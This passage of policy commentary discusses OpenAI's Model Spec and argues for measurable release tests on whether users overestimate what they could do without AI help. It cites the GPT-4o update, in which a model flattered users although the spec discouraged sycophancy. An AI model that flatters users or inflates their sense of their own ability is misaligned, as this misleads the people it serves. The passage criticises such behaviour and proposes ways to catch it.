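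The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to avoid flattery, to express uncertainty where it matters, and not to encourage emotional reliance. It includes less about whether users could do a task themselves. A model could follow all these rules and still leave the parent believing she could have written her page on vaccines unaided.

Neither version sets a measurable target for what users should understand or how accurately they should judge their own understanding. The GPT-4o episode shows why that matters, since the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the update went out. OpenAI concluded that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" and promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release. It could do the same for users' self-assessment, for instance by holding back any model whose users overestimate their unaided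 scores by more than the previous model's users did.
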